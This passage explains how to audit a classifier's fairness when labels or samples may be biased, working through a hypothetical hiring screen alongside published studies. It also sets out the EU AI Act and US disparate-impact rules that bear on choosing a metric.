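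The researchers then trained 18 models on each dataset, using three model types and six fairness criteria, and calculated how large the gap in each metric could be at different levels of bias. On average, demographic parity was the most robust, followed by the gaps in FPR and FNR. Equalized odds was more fragile than either gap alone because it takes the larger of the two. The predictive parity metrics, which compare positive predictive values (PPV) or negative predictive values (NPV), were the most fragile. The order varied between datasets. Equal PPV was the most fragile criterion in COMPAS and several other datasets, but equal NPV and equal FNR tended to be more fragile in the law school, student and German credit data.

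The hiring example suggests why no single order holds everywhere. Suppose Group 2's labels are correct but 50 more people from the group are missing from the data. The auditor knows nothing about them.

| Group 2 | Measured | Possible true values | People in the denominator of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 36.2% to 41.0% | 1,000 |
| FPR | 20% | 18.7% to 25.3% | 700 |
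| PPV | 63.2% | 55.8% to 67.4% | 380 |
| TPR | 80% | 68.6% to 82.9% | 300 |

The fewer people a rate is calculated from, the more 50 missing people can change it. The acceptance rate always has the largest denominator. PPV is more fragile than TPR when the group has fewer accepted people than qualified ones, and less fragile when it has more. Demographic parity is robust because it ignores who is qualified, so its robustness is a reason to trust the measurement but not to prefer the criterion.

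Small biases can make an audit worthless when they occur together. Fawkes and colleagues audited a model trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing. The largest possible gap then equaled the metric's maximum, so the audit ruled nothing out.

Part of the reason is that the 5% applies to the whole dataset, and the worst case can put every error in one group. In the hiring example, 5% of 2,000 applicants is 100 wrong labels, and about 105 more people would be missing. If all these errors affected Group 2, its true TPR could be as low as 46%, even though the measured TPR is 80% in both groups. An auditor can partly avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group.

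### Narrowing the bounds

Fogliato and colleagues partly agree with the objection that worst cases are too pessimistic to be useful. They simulated several ways in which the chance of arrest might rise or fall with a person's risk of reoffending. The hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores each time, so no simulation was as extreme as the worst case, in which all the hidden reoffenders are on the same side of the cut-off.

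An auditor can narrow the range by adding an assumption. In the hiring example, the auditor may reasonably assume that the screen accepts mislabelled qualified applicants no more often than applicants the assessors recognised as qualified, and no less often than those recorded as unqualified. Under this assumption, the screen accepted between 27.5% and 80% of the mislabelled applicants. This narrows Group 2's FNR from 13.3%–46.7% to 20%–37.5%, and its FPR from 17.1%–31.4% to 20%–27.5%. The real values are at the lower ends of the narrower ranges, because the screen accepted exactly 80% of the mislabelled applicants.

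A much stronger assumption is that the errors are random within a group. If the auditor also knows α, each range shrinks to a single value. In Fawkes and colleagues' framework, assuming random errors means deleting the causal graph's arrow from features to the recorded label. The recorded FNR is then correct, as shown earlier.

That precision is dangerous if the assumption is false. Take the earlier case in which the screen accepted 40 of the 100 mislabelled applicants and rejected 60. An auditor who knows the number of errors and assumes that they are random would reach these conclusions:

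| Group 2 | By the recorded labels | Corrected, assuming random errors | Range without that assumption | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 22.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% to 25.7% | 20% |
| FNR | 0% | 0% | 0% to 33.3% | 20% |
| PPV | 52.6% | 78.9% | 52.6% to 78.9% | 63.2% |

The auditor would report that the screen never rejects a qualified applicant from Group 2 and comes close to predictive parity between Group 2 and Group 1, whose PPV is 80%. Both statements are false. Each corrected value is at one end of the wider range, so the auditor could have seen from that range how much the result depended on the assumption. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others afterwards, to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

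The size of the error is no easier to establish than its pattern. Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard methods of estimating the share of reoffenders missing from the COMPAS arrest records. The first assumes that some people in each group are certain to reoffend, so if the group's highest predicted chance of rearrest is below 100%, it attributes the shortfall to missed arrests. Its estimates were 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants, depending on the prediction model. The second assumes that a person's features fully determine whether they reoffend, and its estimates were about 55% and 43%. The researchers doubt both assumptions, and the estimates differ enough to be a good reason to report results for a range of α.

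Outside data can narrow the bounds more safely. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether high-risk patients of different races were equally likely to receive Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug. Once doctors start prescribing a drug, nobody can observe how treated patients would have fared without it, and doctors may act on information that the records omit. The researchers therefore estimated risk from data collected before the drug was available. They found a racial inequity that hidden factors could explain only if those factors were stronger than the important recorded ones.

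### Bounds for doubts about the sample or the groups

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst fairness gap in any population that resembles the sample closely enough. They measure resemblance by how far people's features would have to shift to turn the sample into that population. In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most a distance δ, so only people near the cut-off can get a different decision.

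In the hiring data, a tiny downward shift would exclude the 320 people in Group 2 who score exactly at the cut-off. This would cut the group's TPR from 80% to 16%, while Group 1's would stay at 80%. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that real data have no such cluster at the boundary.

Their method assumes every label and group membership is correct, so it does not protect against label bias. It also keeps the share of people in each combination of group and outcome fixed, so it cannot account for a common form of selection bias. For example, if half of Group 2's unqualified applicants have withdrawn, the full population has a different base rate from the sample, so the method excludes it, however large δ is.

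Sometimes the labels and the sample are fine but nobody recorded people's group. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census records occupation and ethnicity. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) construct many joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, and calculate the acceptance-rate gap for each. In all 25,000 simulated cases, the range of these gaps contained the true value.

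The midpoint of such a range is less reliable. Ramineni and colleagues also averaged the possible values into a single estimate of the gap. The estimate's error averaged close to zero but had a spread of about 15 percentage points, more than the hiring screen's 12-point gap. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

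Other researchers have applied similar methods to different definitions of fairness. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) puts bounds on measures of counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. It applies the method to COMPAS scores by race, age and sex. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses methods from the study of measurement error and includes sensitivity analyses for cases where its main assumptions fail.

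### Reaching a decision without the missing labels

With selective labels, an auditor who uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes needs to bound the effect of that model's errors. Valdrighi and colleagues give sufficient conditions for such a bound. For example, the true gap in accuracy between groups is at most 10 points if the gap measured with the predictions is at most 5 points and prediction errors distort it by at most 5. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter. Nobody can observe the prediction errors among rejected applicants, so the researchers estimate them by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if people with the same recorded features have the same chance of being qualified whether or not the screen accepted them.

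An auditor can sometimes recommend a change without any such assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* considers whether an organisation could replace its current model with one that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in acceptance rates. This matters in US employment law, where a practice that an employer can otherwise justify may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. The paper tests whether the current model could be unbeatable under some pattern of missing labels. If no pattern would make it unbeatable, the paper constructs a single alternative that is better under every pattern.

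For example, suppose the hiring screen accepts 50 applicants from each group who hold a certain certificate, and only 10 of each 50 turn out to be qualified. If the employer starts rejecting these people, then in each group it avoids 40 false positives and adds 10 false negatives. That is 30 fewer errors per group, whatever the unknown outcomes of the people the screen already rejects. Acceptance rates fall from 50% to 45% in one group and from 38% to 33% in the other, so the gap is still 12 points.

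The choice of metric still matters. The ratio of acceptance rates falls from 0.76 to 0.73, so an auditor who uses the four-fifths threshold would count the new screen as less fair. The paper's guarantee covers only the difference in acceptance rates. Its software and first applications to real data are still in development.

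## Finding data errors and building cleaner evaluation data

When the bounds on a metric are too wide to support a conclusion, the auditor needs more information. Some of it may already be in the dataset, because certain biases leave a recognisable pattern. The rest has to come from outside, for example from new labels or an experiment.

### Patterns that a bias would leave

Favier and colleagues work out what a dataset must look like if a given bias acted on a fair world. They consider two such worlds. In one, the groups have equal base rates. In the other, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome regardless of group, so base rates can still differ if the groups' features differ. As in their other results, they assume that errors and omissions depend only on a person's group and true outcome.

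One of their toy datasets has a single feature, a person's highest degree.

| People with a positive label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

If men and women had equal true base rates, label bias could not have produced these data. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Errors that occurred at the same rate for every degree would have broken at least one of these patterns, so the men's labels must be correct and their true base rate is 71%. No woman with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so no unqualified woman was wrongly labeled positive. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of the qualified women were wrongly labeled negative.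 The women's true base rate is therefore between 27% and 41%, far below the men's.

In general, each group's true base rate must lie between these two values, and the groups' ranges must overlap:

1 − (share of negative labels) / (highest share of negative labels for any set of features)

(share of positive labels) / (highest share of positive labels for any set of features)

In a second toy dataset, the ranges are 33% to 83% for men and 17% to 67% for women, so label bias remains possible. Each other combination of world and bias has its own conditions.

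| Assumed fair world | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | The groups' ranges overlap | None, since any dataset fits |
| "We're All Equal" | The two groups' chances of a positive label, plotted against each other, lie on a straight line | One group's odds are a fixed multiple of the other's |

The first toy dataset fits label bias in the "We're All Equal" world. The women's rates of 0%, 50% and 67% are two-thirds of the men's rates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which is what would happen if someone mislabelled a random third of the qualified women. But every dataset also fits selection bias in a world with equal base rates, so an auditor would have to choose between the two explanations on other grounds.

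A dataset can also pass a check when the check's assumption is false. With the assessors' labels, and the original score as the only feature, the hiring data give base-rate ranges of 37.5% to 62.5% for Group 1 and 14.5% to 37.5% for Group 2. The ranges meet at 37.5%, so the data are consistent with both groups having that base rate, even though the true rates are 50% and 30%.

Small samples make the conditions hard to apply. Favier and colleagues built a third toy dataset to fit selection bias in the "We're All Equal" world, and it nearly meets the straight-line condition for label bias as well. The line predicts positive labels for 38.9% of women with doctorates, and the actual figure in the dataset is 40%. An auditor would need well over 10,000 such women to detect that difference reliably. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions require exact probabilities and are too strict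 for real data. They suggest a looser version, in which the auditor switches each person's recorded group, compares the model's two scores, and checks whether the scores or their odds are closer to a linear relationship.

### The Data Bias Profile

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a "Data Bias Profile", a summary of three measurements that need no clean data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but does not say how, and the profile is meant as a step towards a standard method.

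The profile measures underrepresentation as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. It measures proxies with the same proxy-strength score as the study's training experiments. For label bias, it trains a model on the recorded labels and checks how well the model's scores separate positives from negatives. The measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half. The label-bias measure, called separation difference, is the average of two gaps:

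½ × [(AUC₁₁ − AUC₂₂) + (AUC₁₂ − AUC₂₁)]

The first subscript is the positive example's group, and the second is the negative example's group. Group 1 is the advantaged group. A high value means that the model is worse at recognising the disadvantaged group's positives.

When the researchers flipped labels in their test datasets, this measure rose in nearly all of them, though the rise was barely noticeable in COMPAS. They also used the profile to predict whether removing a proxy would help. Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and removing the feature most closely correlated with marital status greatly reduced the model's unfairness. Folktables had weak proxies and a low separation difference, and removing the feature most closely correlated with its protected attribute made almost no difference.

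The hiring example shows how hard it is to interpret a single profile. The table gives results for a model trained on correct labels and one trained on the assessors' labels.

| | Correct labels | A third of Group 2's qualified mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| AUC₁₁ | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| AUC₂₂ | 0.809 | 0.771 |
| AUC₁₂ | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| AUC₂₁ | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Separation difference | 0.144 | 0.167 |

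Most of the separation difference is present even when every label is correct, because Group 2 has a lower base rate and therefore lower scores. An auditor who found a value of 0.167 could not tell that only 0.023 of it came from the assessors. The researchers offer no threshold for excessive bias and note that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The profile is more useful for comparing datasets or choosing which problem to investigate.

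### Comparing labels with a model's confident predictions

An auditor can also look for individual labels that a model confidently contradicts. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (May 2026) adapts this technique, known as confident learning, to images in which annotators have marked the pixels that belong to an object. The audit needs the images, their existing labels and each image's group. It has four steps:

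1. Split the images into five parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. Calculate a confidence threshold for each class, "object" and "background". The threshold is the average probability that the models give the class among pixels labelled with it.
3. Flag a pixel as a suspected error if the model favours the other class with a probability at or above that class's threshold.
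4. Divide the flagged pixels in each image by the number of pixels that either the annotator or the model assigns to the object, and average the result for each group.

The audit also reports whether the annotators' outlines tend to be too large or too small.

The researchers tested the audit on CelebA, a set of 30,000 face images. They shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's outlines unchanged. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no corruption to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the outlines and 15.0% when they shrank half. The rate for men stayed at about 3%. The audit therefore identified the right group and correctly flagged the women's outlines as too small.

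The ordinary fairness metric, which compares how closely the model's outlines overlap with the labelled ones in each group, was much less informative. As described earlier, when the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap shrank slightly while the true gap roughly tripled. At 50%, the model probably still drew roughly correct outlines for women, which disagreed with the shrunken ones in the test labels. At 75%, it seems to have learned to draw shrunken outlines, which matched most of the test labels but were wrong.

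The audit fails for the same reason when the bias is severe enough. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the model learned the error, so its predictions were less likely to differ from the labels. The estimated shortfall in the women's outlines was 2.9%, down from 6.1% when only half of them were wrong.

The suspected error rate can also miss subtle errors or reflect real differences between groups. When the researchers gave one group of microscope cell images looser outlines, affecting about 4% of pixels, the rate hardly changed. In images of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before they added any bias. Annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder to outline.

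The technique suits images because a pixel's class is usually clear from the picture, whereas you can rarely tell from an application whether someone is qualified. Suppose the employer audits the assessors' labels this way, using a model that has learned the recorded probabilities for each score and group. The thresholds would be 0.59 for "qualified" and 0.78 for "unqualified". The audit would flag 200 people in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2, all of whom have correct labels, and would miss all 100 people the assessors mislabelled. The results would also suggest that Group 1 had the worse labels.

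If the auditor knows which group's labels are reliable, the model can learn from them. The same study trained a model to recognise each group's annotation style and then draw every outline in the more reliable group's style. When all of the women's outlines had been shrunk, this reduced the true gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. The researchers recommend having an expert confirm which group to trust, because trusting the wrong one would spread its errors to everyone.

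### Correcting for people missing from the data

Selection bias is easier to correct if the auditor has an unlabelled but representative sample. Take the earlier case in which the labelled data leave out a random half of Group 2's applicants without a degree, so measured TPR is 84% instead of 80%. The employer has a list of all 1,000 applicants, 400 with a degree and 600 without. In the labelled data, half of the applicants with a degree and a sixth of those without one are qualified, so the full group should contain 200 qualified people with a degree and 100 without. The labelled data contain 200 and 50, so the auditor counts each qualified person without a degree twice. This gives a TPR of (180 + 2 × 30) / (200 + 2 × 50), or 80%, the true value.

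This works because the auditor knows that inclusion depends on having a degree. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody knows which kinds of people are missing. It needs labelled data, which may be unrepresentative, and a representative unlabelled sample that records each person's group. They assume that the positives consist of several types of people and the negatives of several others, and that each type forms a bell-shaped cluster in the features. They also assume that the clusters are the same for every group and in both datasets, and that only the share of people in each cluster differs.

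An algorithm fits the clusters to both datasets together and estimates how common each one is in the labelled data and in each group of the population. To correct a group's TPR, the method gives each labelled positive a weight:

weight = (how common such features are among the group's positives in the population) / (how common they are among positives in the labelled data)

The corrected TPR is the total weight of the positives that the model accepts, divided by the number of labelled positives. The corrected FPR uses the same formula with negatives. Chouldechova's identity then gives PPV from these two rates and the estimated base rate.

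Calculating the weight involves comparing the group's positives with the labelled positives, either from that group alone or from all groups together. The pooled version varies less by chance and does not require the group membership of the labelled people.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested both versions on their artificial datasets. Under the strongest selection, the corrected gaps were far more accurate than the uncorrected ones, and their errors grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The single-group version was weakest when the labelled data included only about 125 people from the minority group.

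These tests favoured the method, because the artificial data had exactly the structure it assumes and the researchers gave the algorithm the number of clusters. On real data, an auditor can check whether the clusters fit the features, but not whether the unlabelled people in a cluster have the outcomes the method assigns to them. If the labelled data contain nobody of a certain type, as can happen with selective labels, reweighting cannot add that type. The method also assumes the recorded labels are correct, so the assessors' mistakes would carry over into the corrected metric.

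The researchers also applied the pooled version to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a database that often omits patients' ancestry, so the usual metrics couldn't be calculated from it. The unlabelled sample contained 851,704 variants, each seen in only one population. The estimated gaps between variants found in Europeans and those found in other groups were all below 2.1 points. The largest gap was in PPV, which was 84.0% for Europeans and 82.0% for Middle Eastern people. These results are mildly reassuring about the tool, but they provide little evidence of the method's accuracy because the true gaps are unknown.

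### Collecting better labels

Lenders and Calders created the dataset that *ABCFair* used, which has both biased and fairer labels. Legast and colleagues report that Lenders and Calders added a biased version of the labels to an existing dataset, and that their preliminary experiments agreed with *ABCFair*'s later result about corrections that do well only on biased labels.

Such datasets are good for testing methods, but they can't show an employer which of its own labels are wrong. To find those errors, the employer could reassess some applicants through careful work trials, using assessors who don't know the applicants' groups. The trials would have to include people whom the screen rejected, since TPR depends on how many of them are qualified.

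The number of people required is larger than it may seem. Suppose the screen's true TPR is 80% in Group 1 and 70% in Group 2, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The number of qualified people needed from each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 290

The auditor doesn't know in advance who is qualified, so the number of people to relabel is 290 divided by the group's base rate.

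| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people needed | 290 | 290 | 580 |
| People to relabel, chosen at random | 580 | 970 | 1,550 |
| People to relabel, if mostly rejected applicants | 340 | 600 | 940 |

The last row is lower because the auditor already knows how many people the screen accepted. Most of the uncertainty is about how many of the rejected applicants are qualified, so the auditor should relabel about four rejected applicants for every accepted one in Group 1, and about three for every accepted one in Group 2. If the auditor instead relabelled 100 random people from each group, the chance of detecting the gap would be only about one in six. Detecting a 5-point gap would require relabelling nearly four times as many people as detecting a 10-point gap.

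De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues describe a method by Ji and colleagues that makes estimates from a small labelled sample more precise by adding unlabelled data. The method does not account for selection bias, so the people chosen for relabelling would have to be representative.

A smaller sample can still be useful for estimating how many qualified applicants the assessors missed. They recorded 800 of Group 2's applicants as unqualified and were wrong about 100 of them. If the employer relabelled a random 200 of the 800, it would find about 25 qualified people, about 20 of whom the screen had accepted. It could conclude that the assessors had missed between about 70 and 130 in all. The auditor could then calculate bounds on the metrics from an estimate of the label errors and how they split between accepted and rejected applicants, instead of from a guess.

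### Evidence from audit studies

In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for a trait such as age or race. If employers respond more often to one group, the trait must be the reason. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses a large audit study to test a common fairness correction.

In the original experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as a company might if it wanted to automate its past decisions.

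The correction removed older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then accepted the 16% of applicants it scored highest. A random forest's false positive rate (FPR) was 3.8 points higher for younger applicants without the correction and 3.1 points higher for older applicants with it, so the correction seemed to have gone slightly too far in favour of older applicants.

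That result still relied on employers' biased callbacks as test labels. In an audit study, the two groups should have equal callback rates if nobody discriminates, so the researchers changed test labels until the rates were equal. They chose which labels to change by using a model to estimate how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. Measured against the repaired labels, the corrected random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. The paper's headline disparity of about 10% comes from the neural network result.

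The experiment's design strongly supports the number of labels that need changing, but not the choice of which ones. The models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUCs below 0.6, so their estimates for individual applicants are unreliable. The published procedure also selects the older applicants whose chances depend least on age, although by the paper's reasoning it should select those whose chances depend most on it. This may be a misprint.

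The size of the change is also hard to explain. By the paper's counts, equalizing callback rates means changing about 408 labels in each age group. Even if the random forest had accepted all of these applicants, the FPR gap could have moved by at most 5.5 points, but the paper reports a change of 7.3. Either the procedure changed more labels than it needed to, or the two evaluations differed in some other way. A shift of 5.5 points would still turn an apparent advantage for older applicants into a disadvantage, so it is plausible that biased test labels can hide discrimination, but the 10% figure is much less certain.

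Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point. In another experiment, the researchers resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The neural network's gap was then −11 points on the recorded labels and 27 points on the repaired ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because a fair employer would no longer call both groups back at equal rates when one has more of a useful skill.

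Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that audit studies do not reveal applicants' true quality. Fictitious applicants never do the job, so the repaired labels estimate whom employers would have called back without age discrimination, not who would have performed well. The original experiment also sent only about three résumés to each opening, so it can show that employers as a whole discriminated, but not whether a particular company's records are biased. To find out, a company would have to test its own assessors, for instance by giving them many matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group.

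## Choosing and reporting metrics when the data are suspect

An employer that doubts its assessors still has to choose a metric, and the right choice depends on what is wrong with the data. Hinnefeld and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an auditor needs to know which biases a dataset contains to pick a suitable metric, but needs a way to measure bias to identify them.

### Guidelines from 2018 and how they have held up

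After their experiments, Hinnefeld and colleagues recommended that practitioners start by forming an expectation about the true base rates, before looking at any metric. The table compares their guidelines with later findings.

| Guideline | How it stands now |
|---|---|
| If law or morality requires equal positive rates, most metrics are easy to interpret | True only of metrics that ignore labels, and only on a representative sample |
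| If true base rates differ, reason about how people collected and labelled the data | Holds |
| If base rates differ and the sample may be biased, normalized mutual information is a reasonable choice | Unreliable |
| The ratio of acceptance rates is particularly ill-suited to unequal base rates | Holds for judging a model's errors, though the ratio can expose copied prejudice |
| Label bias is extremely hard to detect when base rates differ | Holds unless the auditor has outside evidence |

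The first guideline overstates how far labels can be trusted. The TPR gap of the model that copies the assessors' labels would be just as hidden if the two groups were equally qualified. Legast and colleagues found that biased labels reversed the ranking of fairness corrections in school data where the two groups passed at nearly equal rates.

Normalized mutual information responded strongly to selection bias in the original experiment, but that bias widened the gap between groups. Selection bias that narrows the gap lowers the measure. If half of Group 2's unqualified applicants withdraw, it falls from about 0.011 to 0.0004. An auditor with only one dataset would take the lower value as a sign of fairness.

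The last piece of advice was to interpret metrics with "a healthy dose of human judgement" when the truth is uncertain. This is still sound but gives an auditor little practical guidance. Sensitivity analysis, which came later, at least shows how much a conclusion depends on that judgement.

### Metrics that a perfect copy would satisfy

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a metric bias-preserving if a model that reproduced every past decision would satisfy it. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity are bias-preserving, because a model that matches its labels exactly makes no recorded errors. Demographic parity is bias-transforming, because a model that exactly reproduced unequal decisions would fail it. Wachter et al. argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which includes correcting existing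 disadvantage, and that anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric should therefore have to justify that choice.

The distinction explains why only demographic parity exposed the model that copied the assessors' labels. It is less useful for identifying where the inequality came from. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) separates data that are wrong or unrepresentative from data that accurately record an unsatisfactory reality. Both problems could affect Group 2. The assessors' mistakes lowered its recorded base rate from 30% to 20%, and unequal schooling might explain why its true rate is 30% when Group 1's is 50%. Demographic parity would require the employer to make up for both. Better records can fix the first problem, but whether an employer should compensate for the second is a question of law and policy.

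### Beliefs about whether the groups differ

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian tie the choice of metric to a worldview. They distinguish the qualities that ought to decide an outcome, such as ability, from the records that stand in for them. Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", the records are faithful, so it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly. Under "we're all equal", the groups don't differ in the underlying qualities, so a gap in the records is a distortion and equal acceptance rates are the appropriate goal. (Favier and colleagues use the second name for a different assumption, which lets base rates differ.)

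The choice of worldview can reverse an audit's result. The screen accepts 80% of Group 1's qualified applicants and 20% of its unqualified ones. If it treated Group 2 the same way, Group 2's acceptance rate would be 20% plus 0.6 times its base rate. Group 2's actual acceptance rate is 38%.

| Belief about Group 2 | Base rate | Acceptance rate under equal treatment | What the actual 38% would suggest |
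|---|---|---|---|
| The assessors' records are right | 20% | 32% | The screen is too generous to Group 2 |
| The groups are equally qualified | 50% | 50% | The screen is too harsh on Group 2 |
| Neither (the truth in this example) | 30% | 38% | The screen treats the groups alike |

Both worldviews are wrong here, and an auditor who adopted either would find bias in a screen that treats the groups alike. Every metric rests on some such assumption, as Friedler and colleagues argue, but the assumption is partly a factual claim that the employer can test by relabelling a few hundred applicants. It makes sense to rely on a worldview only for what relabelling can't settle.

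### Choosing by the harm of each error

Another approach is to choose metrics by considering who is harmed by errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* argues that a high TPR is unambiguously important when the positive label brings a benefit, such as a loan or medical attention, because a low TPR means that people who should have received the benefit did not.

Ruf and Detyniecki's running example has the opposite profile. An insurer uses a classifier to flag claims for a fraud investigation, which honest customers find slow and annoying. A third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent.

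| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All claims flagged | 31% | 38% |
| Honest claims flagged (FPR) | 21% | 43% |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (TPR) | 50% | 29% |

Honest women are twice as likely as honest men to face an investigation. The gap in false positive rates is 21 points, but the gap in the overall share flagged is only 7 points because the classifier also catches fewer of the women who commit fraud. An auditor who cares about honest customers would miss most of the problem by looking at demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal.

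The most relevant metric may be the one the data support least. An insurer learns about fraud mainly by investigating claims, so it may never find out how many unflagged claims were honest, and FPR depends on that number. The auditor should still report FPR, with bounds, rather than replace it with a metric that is easier to measure. Ruf and Detyniecki also recommend documenting the reasons for the choice, which makes it harder to pick a metric afterwards because its result was welcome.

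### Is demographic parity the safe choice?

Demographic parity can seem the obvious metric for suspect data because label errors cannot change a finished model's acceptance rates. It was also the most robust metric on average in a comparison by Fawkes and colleagues. Some researchers treat stability as a virtue in itself. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Brzezinski and colleagues postulate properties that a good measure should have, such as not varying with underrepresentation, and call measures with these properties more "reliable".

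A metric can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. The table applies Hardt and colleagues' two objections to the hiring example. It compares a screen that makes no mistakes with one that accepts 380 qualified people from Group 1 and 380 people chosen at random from Group 2.

| Screen | Acceptance rates (Groups 1 and 2) | Ratio | TPR (Groups 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present screen | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 80% and 80% |
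| No mistakes | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 100% and 100% |
| Careful in Group 1, random in Group 2 | 38% and 38% | 1.00 | 76% and 38% |

Ranking these screens by demographic parity puts them in the wrong order for anyone who wants qualified applicants to have an equal chance. No amount of label error would change the ratios, so their stability does not guard against this mistake.

Demographic parity is also vulnerable to some faults in the data, since acceptance rates can change a lot when people are missing from the dataset. It is most useful as a warning, because a large gap gives the auditor reason to check whether the true base rates differ. The acceptance rates are also worth publishing because they show who gets interviews. Demographic parity is a suitable target if there is a good reason to want equal acceptance rates whatever the base rates are, or good evidence that the true base rates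 are equal, but distrust of the labels is not enough to justify it.

### The EU's duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It doesn't prescribe a metric or threshold, so a provider who reports only a ratio of acceptance rates can't be sure that is enough.

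The hiring screen would fall under these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. The rules for such uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The new date for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

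Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Until a standard on data or bias appears, providers have to work out and defend their own procedure.

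The amendment also affects whether an auditor can measure group gaps. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and auditors need ethnicity data to calculate a rate for each ethnic group. According to a Council of the EU document, the original proposal would let providers and deployers of all AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended Act's new Article 4a on bias detection.

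### What remains of the four-fifths ratio

In US law the ratio was never a complete test of discrimination. A low ratio is evidence of adverse impact, which is only the start of a claim. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion against the EEOC guidelines, sets out three steps under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination:

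1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The ratio is relevant only to the first step and needs no labels, but biased labels can affect the other two steps. At the second step, the assessors' records show that only 42% of the people the screen accepts from Group 2 are qualified. The true figure is 63%, so the screen looks less job-related than it is. At the third step, biased labels can make a better alternative look worse. Of the two models trained on the assessors' labels, the one with equal TPRs is more accurate on the true labels than the one that rejects all of Group 2, but it scores lower on the assessors' labels.

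The opinion would change how much each of these steps matters. It argues that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the claimant must prove that the alternative is equally effective. Good labels would then matter less to the employer and more to the claimant, although the employer usually holds the data. The opinion still allows statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and it does not address age discrimination claims.

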